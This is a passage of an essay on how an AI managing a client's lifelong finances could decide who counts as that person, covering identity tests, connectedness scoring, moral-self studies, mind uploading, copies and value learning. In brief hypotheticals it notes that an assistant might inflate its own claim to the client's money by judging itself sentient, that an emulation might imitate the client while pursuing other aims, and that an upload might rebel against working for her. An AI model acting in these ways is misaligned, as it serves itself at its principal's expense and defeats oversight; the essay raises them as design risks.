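Connectedness fades because it consists of direct links, which break as Mara forgets conversations, finishes or gives up projects, and loses interest in old friends. Continuity survives because each link only has to connect one stage of her life to the next. At 90 she remembers most of what she was doing at 89, and at 89 she remembered most of what she was doing at 88, so the chain reaches back to 40 even if she remembers almost nothing from that age.

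An AI could check for either relation. A *step-by-step test* checks for continuity by comparing each stage of Mara with the stage just before it. A *fixed-reference test* compares every stage with one recorded stage, such as Mara at 40.

Suppose each year's Mara is 99% like the previous year's, and that likeness multiplies over time. Her likeness to the recorded Mara after *n* years is then

*L*(*n*) = 0.99ⁿ.

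If a woman is 99% like she was a year earlier, every year, she always passes a step-by-step test with a 95% threshold. But her likeness to the woman who hired the AI falls to about 90% after 10 years, 82% after 20 and 60% after 50. If medicine kept her alive for 300 years, she would still pass when that likeness was about 5%. She would also pass after any change that somebody else imposed on her slowly enough.

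A fixed-reference test with a 70% threshold prevents this, but it also rejects people who have simply grown old. Mara's likeness falls from 70.3% in year 35 to 69.6% in year 36, so the AI would stop serving her at 76, though that year was no more eventful than any other. The 1,000 units would then have no owner.

Recording a new reference now and then doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the AI makes a second record when Mara is 60, and she passes because she is 82% like the first record, made when she was 40. At 90 she is 74% like the record from age 60 but only 60% like the record from age 40. As in the brave officer's problem, the AI would conclude that the 90-year-old is the 60-year-old, that the 60-year-old is the 40-year-old, and that the 90-year-old is not the 40-year-old.

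### How much the figures depend on their assumptions

The 99% rate is an assumption, and small errors in it have large effects. At 99.5% a year, the fixed-reference test would reject Mara in year 72, when she would be 112. At 98%, it would reject her in year 18, at age 58. To know whether the test would accept Mara for the rest of her life, a designer would have to measure yearly change to within a fraction of a percentage point.

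Multiplication is also an assumption, because it treats recent and original traits as equally likely to change. If every change replaced something original, her likeness would fall by one percentage point a year, and she would fail in year 31.

People may instead have a stable core. If 75% of Mara's traits never change and 4% of the rest turn over each year, each year's Mara is still 99% like the last, because 4% of 25% is 1%. But her likeness to her original self never falls below 75%, and after 50 years it is 78%, so she passes the fixed-reference test for life. Changes that are later reversed would have a similar effect. A woman who gives up religion at 50 and returns to it at 65 regains some of her likeness to the record.

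Real change isn't steady either. Ten years in, a stroke might remove 10% of Mara's remaining likeness in one year. The fixed-reference test would still accept her, at about 81%. The step-by-step test would reject her because 90% is below 95%, even though it would accept a total transformation spread over centuries.

The interval between checks can also decide the result. If the AI tested Mara every six years instead of every year, she would be 94.1% like the previous stage and fail the first check. If it tested her every day, she could lose half her likeness to her starting self in one year and still be about 99.8% like the previous day's self at every check. A designer who uses a step-by-step test has to justify both the interval and the threshold.

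The calculation also treats likeness as connectedness. Two strangers of the same age from the same town may be alike in many ways, so any neighbour could score close to 60%. The AI would also have to check that later traits came from earlier ones, since a replica could have all the same traits.

### Grading instead of a threshold

The designer could remove the threshold and let the AI's concern for each later being vary with connectedness. In the example above, Mara's claim falls from all 1,000 units to none between year 35 and year 36 under a 70% threshold, while a graded claim falls from about 703 units to 696.

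Hendrycks proposes a complete scoring rule of this kind. The agent scores an outcome by taking each being's wellbeing, multiplying it by that being's connectedness to the agent, and adding up the results:

*S*ᵤ = Σᵢ *c*ᵤ(*i*) × *w*(*i*).

Here *u* is the agent's identity pattern, *w*(*i*) is the wellbeing of being *i*, and *c*ᵤ(*i*) is how much of that pattern being *i* carries. The rule is egoism if *c* is 1 for the agent and 0 for everyone else, and utilitarianism if *c* is 1 for every sentient being. Hendrycks mainly asks what an AI has reason to care about on its own behalf, but an AI that serves Mara could use her pattern instead of its own.

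To measure connectedness, Hendrycks treats a pattern as a mosaic of informational tiles. Simple overlap won't do, because Mara shares her language and general knowledge with millions of people who have no special tie to her. He therefore borrows the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. If the tiles are independent of one another, the formula is

*c*ᵤ(*i*) = (1 / *H*(*u*)) × Σ *H*(*X*) / *n*(*X*).

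The sum covers every tile *X* that being *i* shares with the pattern. *H*(*X*) is the amount of information in the tile, *n*(*X*) is the number of beings who carry it, and *H*(*u*) is the total information in the pattern.

Suppose Mara's pattern at 40 contains 100 bits. She alone carries 60, she shares 20 with her husband, and she shares the other 20 with millions of people. Half of the bits she shares with her husband count toward her, so her connectedness is (60 + 10) / 100 = 0.70, plus a negligible share of the bits she has in common with millions. Her husband's is 0.10.

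The rule can then compare changes in Mara's life. Staying in her present job would keep her connectedness at 0.70 and give her a wellbeing of 50, for a score of 35. A new vocation that reduced her connectedness to 0.60 and raised her wellbeing to 70 would score 42, so the AI should help her pursue it. A drug that kept her permanently blissful might raise her wellbeing to 100 but reduce her connectedness to 0.20, for a score of 20. Hendrycks makes the same argument against Nozick's experience machine, which simulates a perfect life for a person floating in a tank. The person in the tank soon has little connection to the person who chose the machine, so most of the pleasure doesn't count as belonging to the person who chose it.

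Hendrycks covers the future by adding up connected wellbeing over time. He argues that the AI needs no separate discount rate, because information degrades as it passes through a chain of stages. He cites the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory which shows that processing can't increase the information a later stage holds about an earlier one. But the theorem doesn't show that any information has to be lost, or how fast, so the designer still needs evidence about the rate.

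He also points out that ordinary measures of information give random noise a high score, so a scrambled mind could appear rich. He proposes measuring "effective complexity" instead, which counts only organised structure.

In one of Hendrycks's models, a typical person carries 0.577 of the pattern, their spouse 0.093, an only child 0.085, a best friend 0.020, and a foreign stranger less than a trillionth. These figures are illustrative. Hendrycks calls the decay rates and hours of exposure behind them informed guesses, and the figures would change for somebody with no spouse or with many close friends.

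### Objections to grading

The most serious objection is that the formula would give a person less weight as dementia progresses, just when she needs the most help. Suppose Mara loses 50 of the 60 bits that only she carried and all 20 that she shared with her husband. Her connectedness falls to 0.10, while his rises from 0.10 to 0.20 because he is now the only carrier of the shared bits. An AI that followed the formula would then count a benefit to him as twice as important as an equal benefit to her.

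Hendrycks's partial answer is that relieving severe suffering usually does far more good than adding to comfort. If pain relief is worth 30 to Mara and a better holiday is worth 5 to her husband, the scores are 3 and 1, so Mara gets the relief. An optional version of the formula gives extra weight to people who are badly off. These points protect her from agony, but she still loses whenever the benefits are equal.

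The AI could also benefit from Mara's decline. Hendrycks estimates that a sentient AI companion might have a connectedness of 0.070, higher than a best friend's. If such an AI had recorded 30 bits of Mara's private history and she then forgot them, its connectedness would be at least 0.30, three times hers. He gives an AI that isn't sentient a connectedness of zero, so the size of the problem depends on whether the AI counts as sentient. I would not let an assistant judge whether it is sentient when its share of the money depends on the answer.

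A designer can avoid both results by using two rules. One rule, such as continuity of the organism, would determine who receives care. The other would use connectedness to decide how much an earlier Mara's wishes count later. Her forgotten memories would then not entitle the husband or the AI to anything. Some philosophers defend a similar separation. Gurba (2023), in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?*, reports that Eric Olson and David Shoemaker consider numerical identity irrelevant to self-concern and moral responsibility. Gurba disagrees and argues that any account of identity has ethical implications.

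Even if Mara is the only beneficiary, grading can lead the AI to give her too little in old age. Multiplying all her benefits in a given year by 0.6 changes how they compare with benefits in other years, though not which of them is largest. If the AI can spend 100 units on Mara now or save them for nursing when she is 90, it will save them only if the nursing would do her at least 1.65 times as much good as spending them now. Parfit's defenders might accept this as rational, but someone who hires an AI for lifelong care would probably be alarmed by it, so the designer should at least tell her.

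Grading also affects promises and debts. *Later Selves and Moral Principles* (Parfit, 1973) argues that weaker connectedness can reduce both what people deserve for past acts and how far past commitments bind them. If Mara borrowed 200 units at age 40, a simple proportional rule would have her repay about 121 at age 90. No lender would agree to that, so the AI needs an all-or-nothing rule for contracts and ownership even if it grades its concern for her welfare.

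Reid would have objected to any grading of identity, because he thought identity is fixed, precise and the foundation of all rights and obligations. Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, answered that identity is all-or-nothing only in its logic and is by nature a matter of degree. A country can have an exact legal date of independence even though its people came to see themselves as a nation over generations. Similarly, the AI can treat Mara as one legal person without assuming that every stage of her life is equally close to every other.

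Nobody has an accurate way to measure connectedness. This is a practical problem for grading, but a threshold test needs the same measurement. When Mara is close to the 70% line, an error of one percentage point can make her lose everything under the threshold test, but only about 10 of the 1,000 units under simple grading.

### Which changes make someone seem like a different person

A designer who wants to measure likeness must also decide which traits count most. In experiments, ordinary people judging whether someone is still the same person give moral traits more weight than Locke's emphasis on memory would suggest.

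Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, told 148 Americans about Jim, who has a partial brain transplant after an accident. Each participant read one of five versions and rated the statement "The transplant recipient is still Jim" from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 when Jim's mind was unchanged, 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects, 3.7 when he lost either his memories of his life or his desires, and 4.8 when he lost his moral conscience. Since 4 was neutral, participants on average leaned towards calling the man with amnesia Jim, and slightly against calling the man without a conscience Jim.

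In another of their experiments, 209 Americans imagined pills that each removed a single trait, and rated how much a person would change on a scale from 0% to 100%. The average rating was 61% for moral traits, 52% for personality traits, 40% for desires, 39% for memories and 38% for perceptual abilities. The moral traits included vices, and participants thought removing psychopathy would change someone more (74%) than removing empathy (64%). Under a test based on these judgements, Mara could therefore stop counting as the same person because she had become a much better one.

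Feldman and Wong (2025), in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, report a successful replication. *Investigating the Moral Self* describes further work in which moral changes, whether for better or worse, disrupted identity more than memory loss did. People who scored higher on a measure of psychopathic traits emphasized morality less, and sometimes not at all, so the result depends partly on whom the researchers ask. *Me, My (Moral) Self, and I* notes concerns about whether questions like "is he still Jim?" are an adequate method.

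Imaginary transplants and pills are also very different from life with an ill relative, so Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 people whose relatives had a neurodegenerative disease. About three quarters of the participants were spouses or partners. Of the patients, 114 had Alzheimer's disease, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour, and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. Participants rated the patient's symptoms, changes in 64 traits, and how much the patient still seemed like the same person.

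| Average rating | ALS | Alzheimer's disease | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person underneath (1–5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Seems like a stranger (1–4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| Impairment in daily life (1–5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

The three groups did not differ significantly in daily impairment, so general severity doesn't explain the pattern. In a statistical model of all the patients, moral change was the strongest predictor of perceived identity change. An increase of one standard deviation in moral change went with an increase of 0.73 standard deviations in identity change. The figure for language problems was 0.15, and amnesia had no measurable effect.

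I am cautious about concluding that memory doesn't matter. The main model used 15 traits to measure moral change but only one rating for amnesia, and a single rating is usually less reliable. When Strohminger and Nichols analysed the Alzheimer's patients separately, using five memory items, the estimate was 0.52 for moral change and 0.28 for amnesia. The amnesia estimate was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.097), but a sample of 114 is too small to rule out a moderate effect. The participants were also volunteers from online support groups who reported past changes from memory, and each rated both the patient's traits and the patient's identity.

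The choice of weights could decide whether Mara passes a fixed-reference test. Suppose moral traits count for 50%, memories for 20% and everything else for 30%. Total amnesia would leave her at 80%, above the 70% threshold, while a dementia that destroyed four fifths of her moral traits and nothing else would leave her at 60%. If the designer swapped the weights for moral traits and memories, she would score 50% with amnesia and 84% with that dementia, so the AI would reverse both decisions.

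Surveys can help set such weights if the aim is to predict which changes families will experience as a loss. They can't establish whether Mara still exists, because a husband who says his wife seems like a stranger is usually describing how she has changed. In the 2015 study, perceived identity change statistically accounted for the link between moral change and worsening relationships. The AI therefore has reason to expect that Mara's husband may need support if her character changes, but this finding doesn't justify ending payments for her care.

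## Uploads, copies and software models of the person

If Mara ages or develops amnesia or dementia, there is still only one woman who could be her. Uploading could leave one or more minds with all her memories and no living body. An AI that manages her money for life would need a way to determine which of them it works for.

### Three ways to upload a person

The philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes three procedures in *Mind Uploading*. In *destructive uploading*, technicians would freeze Mara's brain, slice it, record the neurons and connections in each layer, and load the results into a program that simulates how neurons behave. In *gradual uploading*, a microscopic device would attach itself to a neuron, learn to reproduce its behaviour and then take its place. Devices would repeat this until no biological neurons remained. *Nondestructive uploading* would copy the brain and leave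 it working. This would require a scanner far finer than any that exists, and Chalmers did not expect one soon.

Even gradual replacement of the brain's neurons would be fast by most standards. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, calculate that replacing a whole brain in 100 days would require replacing 10,000 neurons per second, or a million per second to finish in one day.

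### Brain emulation in 2026

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that reproduces the causal processes inside a brain at some chosen level of detail, whereas a simulation only has to match the brain's outputs. Nobody can yet emulate even a fly's brain. Scientists have complete wiring diagrams for a few small organisms, including a roundworm and the fruit fly, but the largest piece of human brain mapped in similar detail is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. An emulation also needs recordings of neural activity, and no one has recorded 95% of the neurons in any animal. In the roundworm, which has about 300 neurons, roughly half have been recorded.

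In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms itself and feeds, and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. According to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, the company claims that the emulated brain's own circuits drive these behaviours. The Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) explains that the model combines measurements with assumptions. The measurements come from one female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, the contacts between neurons. The resulting map shows which neurons touch and how often, but not how strong each contact is or how learning changes it. The model fills these gaps by assuming that each neuron accumulates current, fires at a threshold that is the same for every neuron, and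 then resets.

The model can still make useful predictions. If researchers activate its sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spreads to the neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, and experiments on living flies confirmed some, but not all, of the intermediate steps it predicted. But all flies feed this way, whereas an upload of Mara would have to preserve what distinguishes her from other women. A model with uniform thresholds and no learned connection strengths would probably lose much of that.

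Mineault (2026) says in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody has uploaded a fly. He examined later demonstrations based on a male fly's wiring, and most of those whose code he could find do not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of one, in which a fly plays a rhythm game, said the fly had overlearned a single track and couldn't play others.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests that emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons estimates that mapping a mouse brain would take about five years and $100 million. He thinks a human emulation is likely in the next few decades, which could be within Mara's lifetime.

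### Whether an upload would be conscious

The designer has to ask separately whether an upload is conscious and whether it is the person who was uploaded. If Mara's upload has no experiences, money that the AI spends on the upload's comfort benefits nobody. If the upload is conscious but isn't Mara, it is a new being with interests of its own, and the AI faces a different problem than it would if Mara herself had moved to a computer.

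No instrument can detect consciousness. Some theorists hold that only biological systems can be conscious, while functionalists hold that any system with the right causal organisation would be. Chalmers defends functionalism by imagining a gradual upload in which devices replace the neurons, each perfectly reproducing its neuron's inputs and outputs. If Mara were uploaded this way, she would behave as before and still say she was conscious. Her consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade or stay. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one tiny component would have ended it. If it faded, she might see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that colours looked as vivid as ever. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that her consciousness would stay throughout.

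A biological theorist can reply that Mara might be that badly mistaken about her own experience, which is strange but not contradictory. The argument also assumes perfect replacements, and if neurons do something that no program can compute, no program could replace them perfectly. Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only systems with the same causal organisation as the brain, so it gives no support to a rough model that merely behaves like Mara in most situations.

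It also doesn't settle who the upload is. Chalmers points out that a perfect twin would share Mara's organisation and still be a numerically different person.

### Whether an upload would be the same person

Chalmers gives an argument against surviving a destructive upload. Suppose a scanner copies Mara without hurting her, and she gets up and goes home. Most people would say that she is Mara and that the upload is somebody else. Whether her brain survives the scan seems to make no difference to what the upload is. So if the upload isn't Mara when she goes home, it isn't Mara when the scan destroys her brain either.

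A closest-continuer theorist accepts the claim about the harmless scan but denies that it applies when the scan destroys the brain. In that case the upload is Mara's closest successor, so it counts as her, but this makes its identity depend on what happened to a separate body. Chalmers prefers to treat the harmless scan as a case of fission, in which Mara survives as both the woman and the upload without being identical to either. This reply relies on Parfit's claim that identity is not what matters.

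The theory of psychological branching identity denies the starting claim and holds that Mara's identity continues in both the woman and the upload. Its defenders point out that patients who lose one brain hemisphere to surgery seem to remain conscious and to remain themselves. When surgeons instead cut the main connection between the hemispheres to treat epilepsy, some researchers think tests show signs of two separate streams of consciousness. Either hemisphere would have continued the patient's identity if the other had been lost, so the defenders conclude that both do when neither is lost. This evidence is only as strong as the claim that there are two streams. "Identity" in this theory also can't mean being the same person in the usual sense, because the woman and the upload would then be the same person as each other, even if one were asleep and the other awake. It has to mean a relation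 that two people can each have to one earlier person.

Chalmers also gives an argument for survival. Suppose that surgeons replace 1% of Mara's brain with equivalent circuits every month for 100 months. It's hard to believe that any one operation kills her, and if none does, she survives them all. If she can survive replacement over 100 months, it's difficult to see why she couldn't survive it over hours, or seconds, or in an instant, as in a destructive upload.

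A critic can say that survival comes in degrees, so Mara dies a little every month. Chalmers replies that if so, the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains might be killing us too. He thinks pessimists would do better to attack the last step of the argument by claiming that the intermediate stages preserve a person's identity from one system to the next. A ship whose planks are replaced one at a time seems to remain the same ship, but a duplicate built from scratch seems to be a different ship.

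Chalmers leans towards optimism about destructive uploading but would hesitate before undergoing it. An AI couldn't settle whether a person survives the process by deferring to experts, because they disagree about similar cases. In a 2009 survey that he cites, 931 professional philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter. About 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31% the view that the person dies. Among those who favoured a psychological view of identity, 67% chose survival, compared with 12% of those who favoured a biological view.

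### Gradual replacement and scanning

Many people think gradual uploading would save Mara and scanning would kill her. Wiley and Koene argue that it makes no sense to hold both views. They consider only procedures that destroy the original brain and produce the same artificial brain, atom for atom. They add an intermediate procedure, in which devices already inside the brain replace every neuron at once.

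Scanning differs from instant replacement mainly in distance, since the new brain is across the room. But each replacement device also sits perhaps 10 to 100 microns from the neuron it replaces, and over a whole brain these displacements add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres. Instant replacement differs from gradual replacement only in speed. Anyone who thinks distance or speed matters must either name the point at which Mara stops surviving or say that physically identical brains contain different mixtures of Mara and somebody new. Wiley and Koene consider neither option credible.

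This may look like the old paradox in which removing grains one at a time never seems to turn a heap into something else. Wiley and Koene reply that everyone agrees a heap differs from a single grain, but the dispute about uploading is over whether the endpoints differ at all.

The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider object to uploading because a person would have to jump from brain to computer without passing through the space between. Wiley and Koene reply that when neurons are replaced gradually, the function of each one makes such a jump too, and that minds have no location. Their argument about jumps shows at most that Mara survives both kinds of uploading or neither. A pessimist can agree that the two are equivalent and infer that gradual replacement kills her one small jump at a time.

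In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber argues that an object can survive the gradual replacement of its parts without being able to survive their instant replacement. A tree survives when its cells are replaced over the years, but replacing them all at once would produce a new tree. Weber explains this by *immanent causation*, in which an object's earlier state causes its own later state. New parts have to join the object before their effects count as the object's own.

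Weber illustrates this with an object of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become established. If one part changes per unit of time, 97% of the parts are established once the process is under way. The share falls to 85% at five parts per unit, 70% at ten, and zero if all 100 change at once. He then adds a common view of personal identity, on which a person lasts only as long as the hardware that supports her mind. Gradual uploading keeps that hardware going, while instant replacement and scanning don't.

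How slow the procedure has to be depends on how quickly new neurons become established. If they take an hour, about 0.04% of Mara's brain would be new at any time in a 100-day upload, and about 4% in a one-day upload. If they take a week, about 7% would be new at any time in the 100-day upload, and all of it would be new at the end of the one-day upload. Nobody knows how to measure this period. Weber accepts that there may be borderline cases with no clear answer. His argument would not persuade someone who thinks any reliable causal link between earlier and later mental states is enough.

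If Weber is right, the AI can't tell by examining an artificial brain whether it is Mara, because an identical brain could have come from a scan. The AI would need a trustworthy record of the procedure, and a forged record could lead it to transfer her whole estate to a copy.

### Doubts about every kind of upload

Other objections apply regardless of the procedure's speed or distance. Brenner (2024), in *Personal Ontology and Life after Death, Part 2*, considers several accounts of what an uploaded person would be, including a soul, a computer, a pattern and a simulated object, and finds problems with each. Whatever we are now, he doubts that copying someone's mental states to a computer could move that person there. He therefore disputes the inference that Mara is in the computer because the upload has her mental states.

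Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, like a novel, rather than a particular thing, like one printed copy. Mara could then have many instances, as a novel has many copies. Since the leading theories of personal identity treat the mind as a particular thing, Goldwater concludes that they are incompatible with uploading and that Chalmers's defence of it fails.

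In *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, Gäb (2023) cares about whether he himself would go on having experiences after being uploaded. The upload would remember his life and claim to be him whether or not he did, and no theory explains what makes an experience his. He still thinks a dying person should probably accept an offer to be uploaded, because they have nothing to lose.

That reasoning would suit an AI that makes Mara's medical choices. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that a destructive upload counts as survival, and it expects the upload to last 100 years. Uploading then gives Mara an expected 30 years of life. She would lose years by uploading at 40, with 45 years of ordinary life ahead, but gain them if she had only a month to live. The 30% is a guess about philosophy, so the AI should ask Mara for her own figure.

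The views disagree about who would hold her 1,000 units after each procedure:

| View | Gradual replacement | Scan that destroys the brain | Scan that leaves her unharmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living organism | The woman, now with an artificial brain | Nobody | The woman |
| Psychological continuity, if unique | The upload | The upload | Nobody |
| Closest continuer | The upload | The upload | The woman |
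| Branching identity | The upload | The upload | Both |
| Weber's view | The upload | Nobody | The woman |

### Rules for ten Maras

Suppose there are now ten claimants: the original woman and nine uploads. All ten are conscious, remember hiring the AI, and want it to keep working for them.

The AI could serve only the original. This rule is easy to apply and gives nobody a reason to make copies. Chalmers finds it natural that the biological original keeps the possessions and friends, while the upload has some rights but no claim to those. But the rule leaves nine beings who have Mara's attachments without any money. It also fails if a destructive scan leaves no original to serve.

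Giving every copy full standing multiplies Mara's claims by ten. The AI would owe 10,000 units but have only 1,000. If it drew on a shared fund, other people would receive less. Suppose Mara and nine neighbours share 10,000 units equally. With ten claims out of 19, the Maras would together receive about 5,263 units, and each neighbour's share would fall from 1,000 to about 526. Everyone would then have a reason to copy themselves. The AI would also have a reason to copy Mara if its goal were to increase the total satisfaction of all the Maras, because it could create contented copies.

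Dividing one share equally gives each Mara 100 units, so copying no longer brings in more units. But if an upload costs 150 units a year to run, no upload can afford a full year, although 1,000 units could have run six for a year. Equal division also exposes the woman to theft. Someone who stole her scan and started nine copies would reduce her share from 1,000 units to 100 without accessing her account.

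An agreement made before the upload can avoid some of this. Mara might decide that the woman keeps 600 units, the upload receives 400, and whichever of them is copied again splits that share with the new copies. If the upload then made three copies, it and the copies would have 100 each, and the woman would still have 600, rather than the 200 she would have if all five shared equally. Because Mara makes the agreement before the split, she has a reason to be fair to both sides.

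The AI cannot tell from the agreement whether the upload is bound by it, because that depends on whether the upload is Mara, who made the promise, or a new person who only remembers making it. A designer can avoid this problem by treating the agreement as a gift with conditions, which doesn't depend on who the recipient is. People who arrange to have their brains frozen already face a version of this choice, because they can leave instructions about later uploading. Chalmers notes that their philosophical views may affect which instructions they should leave.

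An upload should have some protection that doesn't depend on an agreement about Mara's money. A conscious upload can suffer whether or not it is Mara, so anyone who creates one should first set aside enough money to run it. Decisions about a particular body or computer should stay with the person who depends on it, because otherwise nine uploads could outvote the woman they were copied from on whether she has surgery.

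### Editing, resetting, merging and speed

Because software is much easier to change than a brain, the small changes that a step-by-step test lets through over decades could add up almost at once. With a 95% threshold, seven edits of 5% each would all pass and leave Mara about 70% like the original, even if they all happened within a second. Chalmers thinks it reasonable to hold that a person survives a complete overhaul if each stage is psychologically continuous with the last. An AI using a test based on that idea would need rules about who ordered the edits and how long Mara had to live with each one before the next.

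Resets make an upload's consent harder to trust. Restoring last month's backup deletes a month of memories, including those of any promises made in that time. Someone who wanted Mara's upload to sign a bad contract could ask, reset her if she refused, and ask again in different words. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 92%. She would remember only the request she agreed to. The AI should therefore keep a log of resets outside the upload and disregard any agreement obtained through repeated trials.

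A reset also makes "the stage just before" ambiguous. The restored Mara comes after yesterday's Mara in time, but she developed from last month's. A step-by-step test has to follow the causal history, or it will wrongly compare her with yesterday's Mara.

If two uploads merge, the resulting person has two predecessors. She would fail a criterion that requires a single line of descent, although she remembers both lives. Mergers are easier to handle if each upload holds a share, because the shares can be added. Two uploads with 100 units each become one with 200, who should also inherit both sets of debts. If every copy had full standing instead, merging would halve their combined claims, so uploads that wanted to reunite would have a reason to stay apart.

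Rules that use calendar time fail when an upload runs much faster than a person. A fixed-reference test that rejects Mara after 36 years of ordinary change would reject an upload running at 1,000 times human speed after about 13 days. A yearly check would come only after the upload had experienced 1,000 years, so the AI should schedule its checks by the upload's own time. It would also have to decide how long a fast client must wait for a slow one. If the woman takes a day to answer a question, her upload waits for what feels like nearly three years.

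Fast uploads would be expensive too. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale emulation needs about 10¹⁹ calculations a second. If that is enough to run at ordinary human speed, running 1,000 times faster would need about 10²². If costs rose in proportion, a budget that could run an upload for ten years at human speed would last less than four days at the faster speed.

### Software models trained on Mara's records

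Suppose Mara dies and her family trains a language model on her letters, messages and recordings. This *digital doppelgänger* talks like her, can describe the holidays she wrote about, and sends the AI a request for the 1,000 units.

Chalmers discusses a related possibility he calls reconstructive uploading, in which a superintelligent AI rebuilds a mind from brain scans, genetic material, video, writings and other people's testimony. If the result had nearly the same functional organisation as the original brain, he thinks the arguments about ordinary uploads would apply, except that the upload would come after a delay. Someone who thinks Mara survives a destructive scan could then say that being reconstructed was like waking from a long coma.

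A language model trained on Mara's words doesn't meet that condition, because it is a simulation and not an emulation. Many different minds could have written the same letters, and the records can't show which of them was hers. The model fills gaps in the records with whatever it learned from other people. Chalmers's argument about gradual replacement gives no reason to think the model is conscious, although it doesn't show that the model isn't.

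The persistence criteria mostly exclude the doppelgänger. It is not Mara's organism or her continuing hardware. Psychological continuity requires her memories and intentions to produce later ones, and a description of a memory in a letter is not itself a memory. A closest-continuer rule excludes the doppelgänger less securely, because after her death it may have no rival. It would then be excluded only if it were not close enough to her, so the designer should specify how close a continuer must be. Under pattern theories such as eigenism, it could count as a small part of her.

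A software model's output saying that it is Mara is no evidence that it is, since her family could train a second model to output the opposite. If such output were enough to establish identity, three companies with the same records could produce three heirs. The AI can use a model's predictions to judge what Mara would have wanted, but even accurate predictions don't give the model any right to her money.

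### Whether aligning an AI amounts to uploading its client

Some alignment researchers suspect that the adviser will not stay distinct from the client. To act well for Mara in unfamiliar situations, an AI has to predict what she would want. The better its predictions get, the more completely it must represent her mind, until it is in effect emulating her. On this view, aligning an AI with one person is a slower way of uploading that person. An accurate, faster copy of a human would also be the clearest case of an AI that is more capable than a person and has that person's values.

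People help friends and children without emulating them, but this is weak evidence against the claim that only an emulation of Mara could be perfectly aligned with her, because the helpers' goals only partly match those of the people they help. A stronger objection is that understanding Mara doesn't make an AI care about what she wants, so even if a good assistant needs an accurate model of her, having one isn't enough. The claim also assumes that her values can't be worked out in any simpler way, which nobody has shown.

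Training a system to emulate Mara from her behaviour could produce a more capable mind that imitates her but has other aims. To predict her, the system must estimate the probabilities of many things she might do, which is harder than behaving as she would. One suggested remedy is to give the system recordings from her brain, which make prediction easier, and then use older and older recordings as training proceeds. No one has demonstrated this for a human being.

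Even a flawless emulation might not put its original first. Most people feel some loyalty to their earlier selves, and an upload of Mara would probably feel some towards her, but she would still be alive and want the same money. Suppose Mara would spend 700 of her units on her own future and 300 on other people. An exact copy would have the same priorities, except that "my own future" would now mean the copy's future. If the AI took its instructions from the copy, the 700 units would go to the copy, and Mara could hope for a share only of the remaining 300.

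The designer could edit the upload so that "me" refers to the woman. The upload would then no longer be an exact copy, and she would have to trust the edit instead of its resemblance to her. It would also change as it ran, especially at high speed, so it would need to keep consulting her. If it were conscious, it might resent working for someone else without pay and try to take back what it saw as its own life.

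## Learning a person's values and correcting them for error

An AI that knows which being is Mara still has to learn what she values. Copying her behaviour isn't enough, because she makes mistakes and would want the AI to avoid them. Correcting for her mistakes is also risky, because the AI may treat an unusual preference as an error.

### Four kinds of evidence

The AI can learn from Mara's instructions, her choices, the principles she states, and predictions from a software model of her. These sources can conflict. Suppose she has a heart condition and her surgeon offers an operation. She has told the AI to book whatever the surgeon recommends. She has also postponed every operation doctors have offered her, and she likes to say she would rather have a short, active life than a long, careful one. A language model trained on her messages predicts she will refuse.

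Mara's instruction is the most direct evidence, but she gave it before she knew what the surgeon would recommend. Her past choices show what she did when something was at stake, though a fear of hospitals could have led to the same choices as a considered preference for avoiding surgery. Only her principle contains a reason. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a preference only ranks two options, and that an AI which doesn't know why a person holds it will struggle to extend it to new options in ways that person would endorse. But principles are vague, and Mara's doesn't settle whether a year of recovery followed by thirty active years would count as "careful".

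The software model's prediction adds less evidence than it seems to. Suppose her past choices favour refusal at odds of 3 to 1, and the model, which is right three times out of four on yes-or-no questions like this one, also predicts refusal. If its prediction were independent evidence, the odds would rise to 9 to 1. But if the model learned only from those same choices, the odds should stay at 3 to 1, because raising them would count the choices twice.

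Any single kind of evidence is also noisy. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) treats choices and stated valuations as two imperfect measures of one preference. If Mara takes 50 units in cash over a gamble, then says the gamble is worth 60 to her, an error in either answer could explain the mismatch. The AI shouldn't assume the two kinds of answer are equally reliable. In the paper's analysis, choices are noisier than valuations if people's preferences are stable.

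### Why choices don't separate values from mistakes

AI researchers often assume that people pick better options more often, but not always. In the most common version, *Boltzmann rationality*, the probability that someone makes choice *c* is

*P*(*c*) ∝ exp(*β* × *U*(*c*)).

Here *U*(*c*) is the value she can expect from the choice, and *β* measures how reliably she picks the better option. She chooses at random when *β* is zero and makes fewer mistakes as *β* grows.

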